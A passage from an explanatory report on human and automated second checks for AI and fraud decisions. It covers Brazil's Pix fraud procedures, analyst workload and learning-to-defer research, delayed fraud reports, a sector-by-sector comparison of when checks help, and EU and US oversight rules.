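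Checks after payment recover little. In 2025 the complaints procedure returned only 9% of the money in accepted cases. Another 82% was lost because the receiving account was empty or held too little. In one case from the central bank's training material, the accounts that received money from five victims passed it on within two to four minutes. The criminals moved R$863,000 through four rounds of transfers in under five hours. Since a warning from one bank to another takes one to three minutes, even a victim who complains immediately may be too late.

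Brazil has since tightened the procedure. From February 2026 the rules have required the receiving bank to block the money as soon as it receives the complaint, without analysing the case first, although the central bank didn't enforce this until May. Since May banks also have to trace the money to the accounts that received it next. When Zeimarani and colleagues wrote their paper, the central bank's published figures only ran to April, so those figures don't show whether the tracing works.

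A hold gives an analyst time to review a payment, but the payment is accepted by default at the deadline. A fraudster who knows this has a reason to send payments when few analysts are working, or to send many suspicious ones at once so that some holds expire before anyone reviews them.

The receiving bank could be a useful second check because it has different evidence. The sending bank knows its own customer's habits, but it sees only a summary of the receiving account, including its age, number of recent payments and any fraud warnings. The receiving bank can see the account's full history, including whether its owner usually passes money on within minutes.

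Card payments are easier to undo than Pix transfers because card issuers can often reverse a disputed payment. A check made after a card payment can therefore still get the customer's money back, although a shop or bank may bear the loss.

### Too many alerts for the analysts

In the Pix simulator, under one fixed rule for raising alerts, 52% of alerts expired before anyone reviewed them. Matching analysts' shifts to the hours when alerts arrived cut this to 2% without adding any working hours.

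Suppose 100 fraud alerts arrive in a busy hour and 20 in a quiet one, and the analysts on duty can review 60 in each. The team could review all 120 alerts across the two hours, but 40 expire in the busy hour while some analysts sit idle in the quiet one. Moving those analysts to the busy hour would fix this without a better model.

Zeimarani and colleagues also compared fixed thresholds with a rule that accounted for queue length. Fixed thresholds gave better results with a full team, but this advantage disappeared when they halved the team. A bank with plenty of analysts may therefore gain little from adjusting its thresholds to the queue, even though this helped in Saketos and colleagues' experiments. The simulated analysts have an assumed accuracy, so real teams could behave differently.

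Analysts also differ in skill, so it matters who reviews which case. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that if one fraud analyst is better than the others at everything, most methods for learning to defer would send that analyst every case. The best analyst should instead get the cases that the others are most likely to get wrong.

Suppose Ana has a 95% chance of judging a first alert correctly and a 90% chance on a second, while Bruno's chances are 94% and 60%. Each has time for one alert. If Ana takes the first and Bruno the second, the expected number of correct decisions is 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55. If they swap, it is 0.90 + 0.94 = 1.84. Ana is better at both, but swapping helps because Bruno is nearly as good as Ana on the first alert and much worse on the second.

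Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, automated this kind of assignment. Their system has three parts:

1. A fraud model estimates the probability that a payment is fraudulent.
2. Another model estimates how likely each analyst is to judge that payment correctly. It learns from past cases that only one analyst reviewed, which is the kind of record a bank is likely to have.
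3. An optimiser assigns the whole batch of cases to the fraud model or to analysts. It minimises the expected cost of errors without giving anyone more work than they can do.

Alves and colleagues' system reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% in tests with teams of nine simulated analysts. They trained the fraud model on all cases, including those that analysts would normally handle. Some earlier methods let the model specialise in the cases it keeps, which leaves it weak on the others. If half the analysts were off sick, such a model would have to decide cases it had never learned to handle.

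Simulated analysts are common in this research because few public datasets record several people's decisions on the same cases. *FiFAR* (Alves, 2023) provides a synthetic bank account fraud dataset with decisions from 50 simulated analysts, who have different biases and limited time. Researchers can use it to compare methods under 300 sets of conditions, but how much these methods would help a real fraud team remains unknown.

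### Late reports and missing outcomes

A bank learns about a missed fraud only when somebody reports it. In the Pix simulator, about a third of victims report the fraud after a median of 20 minutes, and the rest after a median of five days. These delays are based on complaint statistics. Five days after a group of payments, the bank would still be missing about a third of the eventual reports.

This makes a fraud check look better than it is. In the earlier example, the second check leaves 855 frauds flagged and 145 missed, so the true catch rate is 85.5%. After five days, victims would have reported only about 98 of the missed frauds, so the bank would calculate a catch rate of 90%. An algorithm that uses these reports to adjust its thresholds would also be reacting to old frauds.

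A bank may never learn whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* explains that a bank may only discover fraud if it lets the purchase through. A bank that blocks every payment with a high fraud score therefore can't tell from later reports how many were legitimate. It could have analysts closely investigate a random sample of blocked payments, much as Selective Strong Verification sends a few high-confidence cases to a more thorough check. It could also let through a small random share of the low-value payments it would otherwise block, if it were willing to cover the losses.

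The most natural second check is to ask the customer. This works well if a criminal has taken over the account, because the owner will deny making the payment, but badly if the criminal has tricked the customer into paying, because the customer will confirm it. Zeimarani and colleagues assume that 63% of frauds are scams that trick the customer in this way and 21% are account takeovers. No public source gives the real proportions, but if these are roughly right, asking "Did you make this payment?" would miss most fraud.

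Fraudsters also change their methods when a check starts to work. They can replace a blocked account with a new one, or learn which amounts attract attention. A fixed limit is harder to get around than a fraud score. Pix limits transfers from individuals' accounts to R$1,000 between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m. unless the customer has raised the limit. The rule doesn't detect fraud, and criminals can wait until morning, but they can't get a larger payment through at night by making it look legitimate.

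Stricter rules can seriously harm people who are wrongly suspected. Since September 2025, Brazilian banks have had to reject all Pix payments, except refunds, for customers they mark as involved in fraud. A rule from September 2026 lets customers challenge the mark and requires a decision within seven days. That helps correct false alarms, but a week without Pix payments could be very hard on a small shop.

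### Which sectors need a check most?

How much a sector needs a check and how well a check would work there are separate questions. Let *e* be the probability of a wrong answer and *H* the lasting harm from acting on one instead of using the default. The expected harm per decision without a check is then *eH*, which measures the need. If the check has a catch rate of *c* and a false alarm rate of *f*, and using the default in place of a correct answer does harm *D*, the benefit of the check is

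*ceH* − (1 − *e*)*fD* − the cost of running it

Suppose a diagnostic model and a coding model are each wrong 5% of the time, and a check on either raises a false alarm on 10% of correct outputs. A wrong diagnosis does 100 units of harm, the check catches half of them, and replacing a correct diagnosis with the default does 20 units of harm. Without a check, the expected harm is 5 units per decision. The check prevents 2.5 units but its false alarms add 1.9, so it removes 0.6 units, or 12%, before its running cost. Faulty software does 10 units of harm, the check catches 90% of it, and delaying a good release does 0.5 units. The expected harm without a check is 0.5 units, and the check removes about 0.4 units, or 80%. These figures are invented, but they show that a check can remove a much smaller share of the harm in a sector where the expected harm is ten times as high.

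The table compares six kinds of decision on five criteria. The harm and whether it can be reversed determine how much a decision needs a second check, and the other criteria largely determine how well the check works. The entries are rough judgements, and individual cases vary widely.

| Decision | Harm from a wrong acceptance | Can anyone undo it? | Time for a check | Safe default | Is checking easier than answering? |
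|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Death or lasting injury | Often not, if treatment comes too late | Minutes in an emergency, days in screening | Sometimes a standard treatment | Sometimes, if a test can settle it |
| Card fraud | Mainly lost money | Often, with a refund | Seconds | Declining the payment, at some cost to the customer | Yes for a stolen card, often not for a scam |
| Aircraft control | Many deaths | No | A fraction of a second to a few seconds | A proven simple controller | Yes, for limits on position and speed |
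| Reactor shutdown | A release of radiation | No | Seconds | Shutting down | Yes, for limits on temperature and pressure |
| Credit or benefits | Debt, or the loss of a home or income | Partly, on appeal | Usually days | Often none that is safe for both sides | For records and rules, but not for predictions |
| Software deployment | Usually an outage, sometimes lost or stolen data | Usually, by restoring the old version | Minutes to days | Keeping the old version | Often, with automatic tests |

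Aircraft control and reactor shutdown need checks most. They are also well suited to checks where instruments can measure the danger, as with the drone monitors and the second shutdown system at Sizewell B. The backups have to be ready in advance, because nobody can design one in the seconds available.

Software deployment is probably the easiest place to use a check, apart from reactor shutdown. Developers can test a new version for hours, release it to 1% of users, and go back to the old version if errors increase. They need much stronger checks before a change that deletes records or exposes private data, because restoring the old program doesn't undo either. They also need stronger checks when the software controls a machine or a hospital's drug orders, because the harm a fault can cause depends on what the software controls.

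Diagnosis has the widest gap between how much a second check is needed and how well it works. The mammography trial suggests that a check can help when a programme has time to settle disagreements. However, the studies in Nairobi and Kano show that a model's comments may do little to change what happens to patients.

Fraud does less harm per case than most other errors in the table, but banks make so many decisions that even small improvements matter. A second check can use separate evidence, and briefly holding a payment is a fairly safe default. The main difficulties are that the check has only seconds to run before payment and that fraudsters adapt to it. Instant transfers need a check before payment more than card payments do, because banks recover little of the money afterwards.

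Credit and benefits decisions seem well suited to a second check because there is usually time for one. A program can easily confirm an applicant's age or recorded income, but a prediction that someone won't repay a loan is much harder to check. If the bank refuses the loan, it never finds out whether the prediction was right.

The safe default also depends on who bears the harm. Refusing a loan protects the lender, but the applicant may lose a home. Stopping a benefit protects public money, but a family may be unable to pay the rent long before an appeal succeeds. For people who already receive a benefit, continuing to pay during a review is usually the safer default, since the authority can try to recover an overpayment later. A new applicant has no payment to continue, so the authority may need to give a small emergency payment while it checks.

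### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These rules don't apply yet. An amendment that the European Union adopted in 2026 sets two main dates:

- 2 December 2027 for uses on a list in Annex III of the act, which includes credit scoring and benefits decisions.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, which should include many diagnostic systems that count as medical devices.

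Systems on the market before these dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office that buys a system now could therefore use it for more than three years before the oversight rules apply.

*Annex III* on artificialintelligenceact.eu also lists systems that rank emergency patients by urgency. Its entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, a system whose main purpose is fraud detection won't count as high-risk, even if it would otherwise qualify. The act will therefore cover a bank's credit model but probably not its fraud model, although both can stop an innocent person from getting money.

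The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply directly to civil aviation, but the European Commission has to take them into account when it writes aviation rules.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, stop it safely, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. But the article sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't generally require a second person or model to check each output.

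It makes an exception for identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule may not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

The amended act may also cover some checkers. Its definition of a safety component includes any part of a product or AI system meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A learned monitor inside a medical device could meet that definition and have to satisfy the high-risk rules itself, so the manufacturer may have to produce a second set of evidence for it.

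On 17 April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on models, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts with enough independence and influence to get a model changed. Banks generally validate a model before using it, but in urgent cases they may use it before validation if they take precautions such as limiting its use. These reviews check the model as a whole rather than each of its answers.

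The guidance also recommends looking at the combined risk from models that share assumptions, data or methods, which is sensible advice for a bank that uses two fraud models trained on the same past cases. But the guidance is not enforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes simple rule-based programs with no statistical or economic theory behind them, so it would cover a statistical fraud model but not a fixed limit on night-time transfers.

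It also excludes generative AI, such as language models, and AI agents that take actions. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of these systems. In November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a framework that covers these systems (OCC, 2026). The framework follows a recent executive order in using "super intelligence" for what most people call AI.

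Under this framework, a bank's controls could be stronger where a failure would do more harm, regardless of how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, examiners may also consider whether a decision can be reversed and how many decisions the system makes. The framework creates no new requirements for banks.

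A person can either approve each output before the bank uses it or monitor the system and intervene when necessary. Monitoring may be enough for a card payment that the bank can refund next week. With an instant transfer, a person who notices the fraud ten minutes after settlement may find the receiving account already empty.
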